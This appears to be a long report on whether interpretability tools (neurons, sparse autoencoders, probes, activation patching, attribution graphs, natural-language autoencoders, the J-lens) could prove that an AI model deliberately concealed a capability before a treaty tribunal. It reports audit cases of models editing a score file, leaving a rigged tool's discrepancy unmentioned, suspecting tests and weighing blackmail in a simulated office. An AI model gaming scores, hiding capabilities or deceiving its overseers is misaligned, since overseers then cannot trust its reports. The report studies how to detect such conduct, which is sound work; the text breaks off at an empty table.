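Goodfire's technical evidence appeared on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

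First they tested whether the weak activations matter. For each token they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron affects the model's output mainly when its activation is unusually strong, so a researcher can mostly ignore the weak activations that make neurons look confusing. But a small average increase in loss could hide a large effect on a rare behavior, and concealing a capability from inspectors is presumably rare.

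Tigges and colleagues next traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or jobs. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The third test is the closest to what a tribunal would want. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict which passages the neuron would respond to. The model was right 95% of the time when distinguishing those passages from random text. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

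Random text is an easy comparison, however. A description such as "secrecy" would separate passages about secrets from recipes and football reports. The inspectors need a description that separates deliberate concealment from open refusals, role-play and confidentiality, and a score of 95% against random text is little evidence that a description can do this.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows project, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic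 description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

A neuron can have one effect and several unrelated triggers, so an inspector who sees that a neuron has a high value on a transcript still has to find out which trigger caused it.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output with the J-lens, a technique Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026. By the time their study appeared, another Fellows project had already improved on it. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) explain that the J-lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise, and that the new J++ lens mostly discards the noisy ones.

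A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had done worse than trained probes on a similar task. Whatever the truth about superposition, labels seem to give a detector an advantage that greater readability doesn't make up for.

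Other results are more encouraging for inspectors. Reading single neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. It also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A state that had promised to remove a capability might therefore wrongly believe it had done so, and its honest mistake would look like concealment to an inspector.

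Shone and Dunlap used different models and methods from Goodfire's, so their agreement gives Goodfire's conclusions some support. However, they are not disinterested outsiders, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

### What the critics object to

Three prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to replies relayed by *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) says in its headline that Nanda objected to stretching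 the word "readable" too far.

These critics have also questioned SAEs. Potts is one of the researchers behind AxBench, and Nanda worked on DeepMind's negative results. Someone can evidently doubt that SAEs work without believing that reading single neurons does.

Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. That question matters for Hilton's objection because someone may know what each neuron does and still not know what the model is doing, just as a person may look up every word in a contract and still not understand it.

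How much this matters depends on who is relying on the neurons. If the inspectors claim that a particular neuron represents concealment and that it affected the model's denials, they need to understand that neuron and its connections fairly well, but not the other 99.99% of the model. If the accused state claims that nothing in its model represents concealment, it has to account for almost everything in the model, and Hilton's figure would badly undermine its claim.

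*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a 2025 journal paper, also found evidence against neurons. In AlexNet, an image-recognition model even older than InceptionV1, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than directions computed from the activations as a whole. Cammarata could reply that old designs are messy, as he argues about InceptionV1.

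The first broad check on Goodfire's numbers appeared on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models. The group, which posts under that name, allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Larger models have so many more neurons, however, that the number kept rose about twentyfold. It rose in the three other families too:

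| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At the top of that range, a full account of a transcript of 1,000 tokens would involve 286 million neuron readings.

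inneratom-ai also rechecked the model that Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of the removal. Once inneratom-ai counted its neurons as well, the share kept under Goodfire's rule was about 18%, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought it down to 12%. The group had not yet tested whether the neurons' labels are right, which is the part a tribunal would care about most, but planned to do so next.

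These results don't directly refute Cammarata, since a model could use 286,000 perfectly readable neurons for each token, but they do weaken any suggestion that a person could read a large model from beginning to end. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) observes that no one outside the leading companies knows how far the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but considers it reasonable to expect that some of the results will. A treaty dispute would probably concern a model with one of these designs.

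### Reopening a ruling from 2024

Suppose the treaty dispute had arisen in July 2024. The inspectors found an SAE entry labelled "withholding information" that was active on 120 of the 10,000 transcripts. Their experts testified accurately that the leading laboratories used SAEs. The tribunal held that the method was generally accepted and found a breach. In December 2026, the state asks the tribunal to reopen the case.

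The tribunal could keep the most general part of its ruling, that activations carry some concepts in a form people can read. Cammarata, Anthropic and the DeepMind team all rely on that, although they disagree about where to look. But the tribunal would have to withdraw any statement that superposition was established science or that the entries were the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues think SAEs are far from finding a true set of concepts, and they aren't sure that one exists.

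Experts in 2024 accepted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a promising way to explore a model. The tribunal mistook this for acceptance of SAEs as proof of what a model was doing, a use hardly anyone had tested. Courts made the same mistake when they admitted bullet-lead evidence because the FBI had used it for years. Scientific opinion on SAEs as proof has since "materially changed", so under the rule in Venegas a court can no longer safely rely on the earlier ruling.

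The finding against the state could still be right. In Castro, the blood on the watch did belong to the victim, although the laboratory had failed to show it. The tribunal could order new tests if someone had kept the model, the transcripts and the SAE. The inspectors could count how often the entry is active on transcripts known to be innocent, train new SAEs with other seeds to see whether a similar entry appears, and train a linear probe to see whether it picks out the same 120 transcripts. They could also suppress the entry and see whether the model's denials stop. If they had suppressed it in 2024, with a random removal for comparison, their evidence would be much stronger today, because their observations of the model's behaviour would remain valid even if the entry's label and the theory behind it were wrong.

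If nobody kept the SAE, the tribunal couldn't repeat the original measurement. Training another SAE with the same settings would probably not produce the same entry. The tribunal would then have to set the finding aside, unless other evidence supported it.

The state might point out that the tribunal applied the general acceptance test correctly. Most specialists surveyed in mid-2024 would probably have favoured SAEs, and the most damaging comparisons had not yet appeared. Frye protects a party from methods that specialists already doubt, but offers little protection from one they are enthusiastic about and haven't yet tested against something simpler. The inspectors might now offer to replace the SAE entry with a "concealment" neuron, citing the Goodfire and Anthropic studies. The tribunal would then be considering technical evidence that is less than a month old and has well-known critics,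 and no one would have tested whether a neuron for concealment can be distinguished from a neuron for discretion.

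## Judging circuit tracing and text descriptions of activations

A probe, a dictionary entry or a single neuron can at best show that something resembling concealment is present in a model. To find a breach of a treaty against *deliberate* concealment, a tribunal would also want to know why the model denied the capability and what it was "thinking" when it did. Some researchers trace circuits to try to work out which internal steps led to an output. Others train tools that put an activation into words. Circuit tracing has better experimental support, but the descriptions are much easier to read, so a tribunal may trust them more.

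### Copying a value from one run to another

The basic experiment in circuit tracing is activation patching. It needs two prompts that are as alike as possible but lead to different behaviour. In the treaty dispute, the inspectors might change only who is asking. When "a colleague" asks whether the model can do a task, suppose it denies the skill in 10 of 100 runs. When "an inspector" asks, it denies it in 90. The inspectors then:

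1. run the colleague prompt and save the model's activations;
2. run the inspector prompt, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones;
3. let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and count the denials;
4. repeat this at other layers and other words.

If one prompt produces 90 denials and the other 10, and copying the values at one place from the second prompt's run into the first's cuts the denials from 90 to 30, the patch has removed (90 − 30)/(90 − 10) = 75% of the difference between the prompts. If patches elsewhere have little effect, the inspectors have found where the information responsible for that difference passes through.

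Deleting a value can change a model's behaviour just by damaging the model. Patching is less likely to do that, because the model itself computed the new values on a similar prompt. The inspectors should still run a control, such as copying values from another prompt that mentions an inspector, which should leave the denials near 90.

The prompts are the weak point because "inspector" suggests formality, authority, and perhaps a person who isn't cleared to hear certain things, and the patch copies all of that at once. The 75% result shows that the asker's identity affects the answer through that layer, but not that the model intends to deceive.

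A patched run also combines internal states from two runs, and those states may never occur together in ordinary use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute about this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Some researchers warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" that the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may satisfy an engineer, but a tribunal has to decide what the model did in the flagged transcripts rather than what someone can make it do.

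### Graphs of a stand-in model

Patching tests one place at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map many steps at once. Each point in a graph is a feature, and each line shows an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another, or to the output, on one prompt.

To make this manageable, the researchers trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to imitate the blocks that contain the model's neurons. They then traced the steps through a "replacement model", in which the transcoder takes the place of those blocks. The graph therefore describes the replacement model, and where the imitation is poor, it may show steps that the real model never took. Before relying on a line in the graph, the inspectors should change the corresponding value in the real model and check that the output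 changes as predicted.

A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an attribution graph can help explain a model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model's instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output, but that the model should report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Judging from the graph, the model seems to have relied on its own earlier answer, although its response looks like concealment. A feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before it used the tool, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

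Graphs often don't work out this well. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported getting satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, the inspectors would get useful graphs for about 30 of their 120 flagged transcripts. The tribunal should ask to see the other 90, since transcripts whose graphs make no sense might have a different explanation.

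Circuit tracing has at least spread beyond its inventors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have replicated and extended it. That is better support than Lieutenant Nash had for voiceprints, though some of the inventors took part in that work.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

More than one circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Méloux and Portet's team tested this on networks small enough to examine completely. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

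They first looked for every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and found 85. They then tried to explain each part by assigning simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. On average, 535.8 different explanations fitted each part, for a total of 45,543. They also started from the opposite direction, with two ways of computing XOR, and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as expected if the network computed XOR that way. Both ways fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

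As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one explanation under the first approach. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, so the problem might be smaller in language models, which have to do many things. They reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

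Their count is also stricter than a tribunal needs, because they treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same operation in different neurons. It would not help the accused state to prove that a concealment step might be in layer 20 rather than layer 22, but it would help a lot to produce an equally accurate circuit with no concealment step, such as one in which the model treats the inspector as an unauthorised stranger. The inspectors should look for such circuits themselves before the hearing and say how many they found. The patching result would hold whichever circuit is right, because the denials fell when the inspectors changed that value.

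### Training a model to describe activations

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, one that describes an activation in text and one that rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study. The describing half receives the activation in place of a word. Untrained copies write nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente's team first gave them examples. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last word, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be thinking about there. They write that this instruction "deliberately leads the witness", and an accused state's lawyers would cite that admission to challenge the method.

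Reinforcement learning comes next. It rewards the describing half for descriptions that let the other half rebuild the activation accurately, and at the same time the rebuilding half learns to reduce its errors. The researchers score the pair by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 10, and the rebuilt activations' average squared distance from the originals is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect pair would score 1, and a pair that always output the mean would score 0. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

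### What the descriptions added to an audit

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

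In the case of the rigged tool, an inspector might have presented the descriptions as proof of deception because they mentioned it. But deception came up only at the word where the model gave its answer, not at the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A tribunal that saw only the description at the answer would have got the wrong impression.

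The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that the model suspected a test but didn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding test and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. In a separate check on 50 of the company's own coding sessions, the method flagged two because people in them were discussing how to design evaluations, not because the model suspected a test.

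Anthropic also repeated its hidden-objective exercise with AI agents as the investigators. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded only 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The layer the NLA read also mattered. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's odd habits but never the motive behind them.

### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

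NLA descriptions also contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. One description of activations from a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating individual factual claims "with skepticism". They look for themes that recur over several words and try to confirm anything important by other means. More training didn't noticeably reduce the share of false claims.

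They could measure this only for statements about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. The inspectors would be relying on statements like "the model is planning to hide its ability", which can't be checked in the same way.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, written in a research training programme in the summer of 2026, tested how much NLAs depend on Claude's initial guesses. It used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It called a statement plausible if it was true of the text. For one NLA, it told Claude to make every guess false. Claude's description of a text about Latin American textiles, for instance, placed their origin in medieval Portugal.

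| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A tribunal that accepted any NLA with a good reconstruction score would have accepted both. The normal NLA also became less truthful during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstruction improved.

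One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that word, still scored 0.67. Most of the other text may therefore do little to help rebuild the activation, in which case training would not correct errors in it.

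The result may not hold for larger models. The same study cites much better figures for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. That NLA's statements were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure whether the statements are true.

Another experiment is more reassuring. Claude was asked to work a love of ancient Carthage into all its guesses. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, only 0.6% of the NLA's descriptions mentioned Carthage, because praising it didn't help to rebuild the activations. A state that trained an NLA for its own defence would probably find it hard to insert a fixed slogan such as "the model is honest", though falsehoods that vary with the text are more likely to survive training.

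### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns activations into words with less computation, but gives a list of single words instead of sentences. It ranks the words by how much an activation tends to make the model say them, immediately or later.

To build it, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the results into one table of numbers, J. For an activation h, the word scores are

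softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, "norm" is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Apart from the rescaling and softmax, each word's score is a weighted sum, like a probe's. In the two-neuron model with activations of 5 and 2.5, if the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 for "secret" and 0.5 and 0.1 for "sorry", the scores are 3 and 2.75, so "secret" ranks higher. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, because its weights come from W, which is already part of the model.

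The "J-space" consists of the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that it makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but that some kinds of reasoning depend on it. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. An intervention can therefore change what a model reports without changing what it does.

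The safety examples are closer to a treaty dispute. During its audit, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In a simulated office where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional".

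Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in that test, so an inspector who treated the word "blackmail" as evidence of a plan would have accused it falsely. A single word doesn't show whether the model is considering something, rejecting it or just reading about it. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and Gurnee's team calls it "an imperfect tool".

### Reactions to the J-space paper

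Much of the public reaction was about consciousness. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory of how information becomes available for people to report and reason with, but takes no position on whether a model has experiences. In *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Axios counted more than 200 uses of "conscious" in the paper. A month later, Bergmann wrote in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026) that both admirers and critics had often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious like people. The article *J-Space* (2026) had a wearier tone and noted that there had already been several announcements about reading a language model's mind.

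Anthropic also published comments it had invited from specialists. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research but listed important differences from the brain.

The most useful of these comments for a tribunal comes from Neel Nanda, who leads a competing team at Google DeepMind. His group built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced the main findings, some only weakly. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the group made mistakes. Nanda was convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he expected many false positives. He considered the lens more useful for suggesting explanations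 than for confirming them.

Nanda also questioned what one of the interventions showed. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "fake", "fictional" and similar words in the office test, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail. They took this as a sign that its good behaviour had partly depended on suspecting a test. Nanda thought this suspicion probably had some effect, but pointed out that suppressing those words also makes the model less likely to write them, which could change what it does next.

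The lens takes so little compute to build that a tribunal's own expert, given access to the model, could rebuild the inspectors' lens instead of taking their word for it. Averaging over 10 prompts works almost as well as averaging over 1,000, and Nanda's group built a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips.

### Why a tribunal might believe a sentence too readily

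Judges who see a probe score of 0.73 will probably ask how often such scores are wrong. They may be less likely to ask that about a sentence that reads like a confession, such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which an NLA produced during the blackmail test on Opus 4.6. But another language model wrote that sentence, and language models are good at writing convincingly about motives whether or not the activation contains one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions could infer things the activation doesn't encode.

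Detail adds to the problem because a witness who remembers particulars usually seems more credible than a vague one, but the Opus 4.6 NLA was right far less often about details than about themes. The most damning sentence in a description may therefore be the most likely to be false. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. The response to the J-space paper shows how easily readers can draw stronger conclusions than researchers do when findings are described in terms used for minds.

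Selective reading makes this worse. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so inspectors can't practically run it on every word of a long transcript. They have to choose where to run it, and could keep trying until they got a sentence that suited them. The tribunal should require them to choose those places in advance and hand over every description.

### The checks that Anthropic's researchers ran

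Fraser-Taliente's team didn't rely on the descriptions alone. The table shows how they followed up the main findings on Opus 4.6.

| What the descriptions suggested | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the user for a Russian speaker | Looked through the training data | Found mismatched prompts and replies |
| It preferred its own answer to the rigged tool's | Drew an attribution graph | "Ends in 91" outweighed "ends in 92" |
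| It planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" | Changed the description to "mouse", rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model | The rhyme changed about half the time |
| It knew that even numbers earned a reward | Changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered it the same way | It gave more odd numbers than after a random change |
| It suspected a test | Compared tests with real use, steered the suspicion up and down, and made the prompts more realistic | The readings mostly moved as expected |

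The faulty training data are the best evidence here, because anyone can read them without trusting an NLA. The steering experiments did change the model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence because they rely on the part of the NLA that rebuilds activations from text. The experiment with even numbers also appears not to work through Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders would have trouble repeating it. Nanda expects NLAs and the J-lens to both depend on how the model represents words, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between unrelated methods.

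The inspectors could likewise use a description as a reason to run an experiment. If an NLA produces a description of the model hiding a skill from an inspector, they can search the training data for examples that reward denying the skill, or patch in activations from the colleague prompt and count how often the model denies having it. The tribunal could then base its ruling on the training data or the count, without citing the description.

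Intent remains the hardest thing to corroborate, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente's team had the same problem with a model's suspicion that it was being tested. They concluded that their readings could show whether suspicion was higher in one situation than in another, but not how strong it was. Inspectors could similarly show that signs of concealment increase when the model has more to gain by hiding a skill, but they could not give the tribunal a threshold at which concealment becomes deliberate.

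## Deciding whether any method is generally accepted today

As of December 2026, interpretability researchers do not generally accept any method as proof that a model deliberately concealed something. They probably do accept two older methods for narrower claims: linear probes, to show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, and activation patching, to show that a particular internal value affects what the model does. So the accused state can correctly object that "the method is not generally accepted" for proving the breach the treaty describes, but not for some of the steps towards proving it.

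To decide whether a method is generally accepted, a tribunal would have to rely mainly on what specialists have written about their field, which is one kind of proof New Jersey's courts allowed under Frye. Specialists wrote a good deal about the field in 2026, and much of it was critical.

### Ratings of four methods

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run, including on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to work out how the model will behave in new conditions. The inspectors' claim of concealment would be predictive if they could use it to name an untried prompt on which the model will deny a skill it has.

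They rate four families of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. "Attention" here mostly means heat maps of how much weight a model gives each word it has read. A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through concepts that experts labelled beforehand, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. This design makes it readable, but it is little help to an inspector who has to examine an ordinary language model.

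The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement. They explain the low marks for SAEs in some detail. For example, a "refusal" feature found using chat transcripts failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They say much less about probes, and the "yes" they give probes for reproducibility looks generous, given how much a probe depends on the wording of its training prompts.

The table also leaves out circuit tracing and text descriptions of activations. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues complain that the same causal intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also appear to drive one behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

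### No agreed way to tell good results from bad

In their November survey, Barez and colleagues write that researchers in the field measure success in incompatible ways. Those who train SAEs report how well they reconstruct activations, those who trace circuits report how much of a behaviour the circuit reproduces, and those who steer models report how much the behaviour changed. Papers often present hand-picked examples, omit simple baselines and give little information about whether others could repeat the result. Barez and colleagues also think the field rewards persuasive explanations over ones that match the model.

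Some researchers propose judging every method on five criteria: whether its importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its findings hold up under changes such as a new random seed, whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. But they say nobody has yet turned these criteria into shared benchmarks.

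In June, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) called for guidelines that the research community would write and keep revising. Their paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, concedes that there is no widespread agreement yet on what good standards are. Its main example concerns small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. One team published an explanation of how these networks worked in 2023, and another published a conflicting one in 2024. Both papers had passed peer review. In 2025 a third team showed that each explanation was partly right and offered a broader one that covered both. A tribunal that had ruled in 2023 would therefore have relied on a careful, peer-reviewed but incomplete explanation, even though these networks are far simpler than any in a treaty dispute.

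Fazl Barez is an author of all three of these papers, so a tribunal shouldn't count them as three separate opinions. The survey carries the most weight. Its 27 authors come from universities, companies and research institutes, and include Yanai Elazar, who led the early experiments on deleting information from BERT. This group is fairly close to the cross-section of scientists Richardson wanted to hear from in the voiceprint case.

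A method can be generally accepted under Frye even if its field lacks formal standards. Sheindlin accepted the techniques of DNA typing in 1989, when laboratories' rules for declaring a match were still open to serious criticism. But if specialists can't agree on how to recognise a good result, they are unlikely to agree that a particular kind of result proves a breach.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

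The dead salmon paper makes a more specific criticism. In its simplest demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. They found statistically significant links between its activations and whether the review was positive, and a probe had some success predicting this from the activations.

Part of this is an ordinary statistical mistake. If an inspector checks 1,000 dictionary entries for a link to concealment, and accepts any link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 entries will pass even if none has anything to do with concealment. Standard corrections fix that, but they don't solve the problem with the probe, because even a random network passes along some information about the words in its input, which the probe can use.

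A better comparison is with the random network itself. The inspectors could run their whole procedure on the trained model and on 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would have the same chance of scoring highest, so the trained model would do so only 1 time in 21, or 4.8%. Inspectors have little excuse for skipping such checks because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, they take little computation and don't require retraining the model.

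Passing the check would show only that the trained model has learned something the probe can detect, which might still be open refusal. Méloux and colleagues treat this mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim as a separate fault, which better statistics can't fix.

### Rerunning the code

For an accused state, the most quotable finding is that more than 90% of 30 interpretability projects had at least one reproducibility failure. It comes from *The Story is Not the Science*, in which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code, and tried it on those projects.

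The failure rate of more than 90% makes the problems look more serious than they are. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and only ten were published human work. At least 28 projects failed something, so at least eight of the human projects did. But a project could fail because of a missing software package or a redundant block of code. The checking agent ran three times on each project, and one negative result was enough to fail an item. On redundancy, human experts agreed with the agent only 30–40% of the time. The human projects passed 78.9% of all the checks.

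Some failures are more serious. Bai and colleagues found no code for the probe analysis or the attack tests in a published project on making models forget concepts, although the paper reported results for both. Four of the ten human projects didn't properly report the uncertainty in their main results, and none of the 20 AI-written ones did. One AI-written report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. If inspectors let AI agents do their analysis, the tribunal's expert should rerun it.

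The sample is small, and three of the study's authors served as the human experts, one per project. Most of what they found resembles Lifecodes's mistakes in Castro, in that it shows particular teams did careless work or kept poor records. That is a reason to demand the inspectors' code and data, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the techniques are sound.

### The case for the field

Chris Potts, who criticised Cammarata's essay on neurons, defends interpretability in general. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, Potts answers the sceptics one at a time. Some think neural networks are too complicated to explain. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those.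 Others say the research has produced nothing useful. Potts responds by listing improvements that came from it, starting with a leading image classifier that two researchers found in 2013 by studying which parts of a picture mattered to the network.

A tribunal would do best to judge each claim separately rather than dismiss a whole area. Potts has seen several dismissed areas, including neural networks, become central to AI.

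Potts concedes the sceptics' point on safety and could not name a safety success story for interpretability. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals. For now, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of a model's behaviour to assess its risks.

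The record has improved since August 2025. Anthropic used text descriptions to help find faulty training data, which is roughly the kind of case Potts was looking for, although the fault was not dangerous. Anthropic has also used SAE features in an audit, and Google runs probes on Gemini. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have used activations to detect models with hidden, deliberately planted bad behaviour that standard tests missed. But they also report that current internal tools gave AI auditing agents no clear advantage, unlike in Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise.

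Defenders can also fairly say that other parts of machine learning have the same faults and get less criticism. In post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, some reported breakthroughs seem to have come from test material that leaked into the training data, and researchers carried on without declaring a crisis. Reviewers throughout AI often lack the time to run a paper's code, and their workload keeps growing. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025.

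This is a good reason not to treat interpretability researchers' self-criticism as a sign of unusual weakness. It doesn't help the inspectors much, though, because nobody is asking a tribunal to find a state in breach based on a post-training paper.

### Verdicts by method and level

The table applies the three levels from Castro to each family. General acceptance doesn't apply to the fitted tool, so the last column shows how likely it is that the tool can be checked.

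| Family | Principle | Technique, with controls | Fitted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
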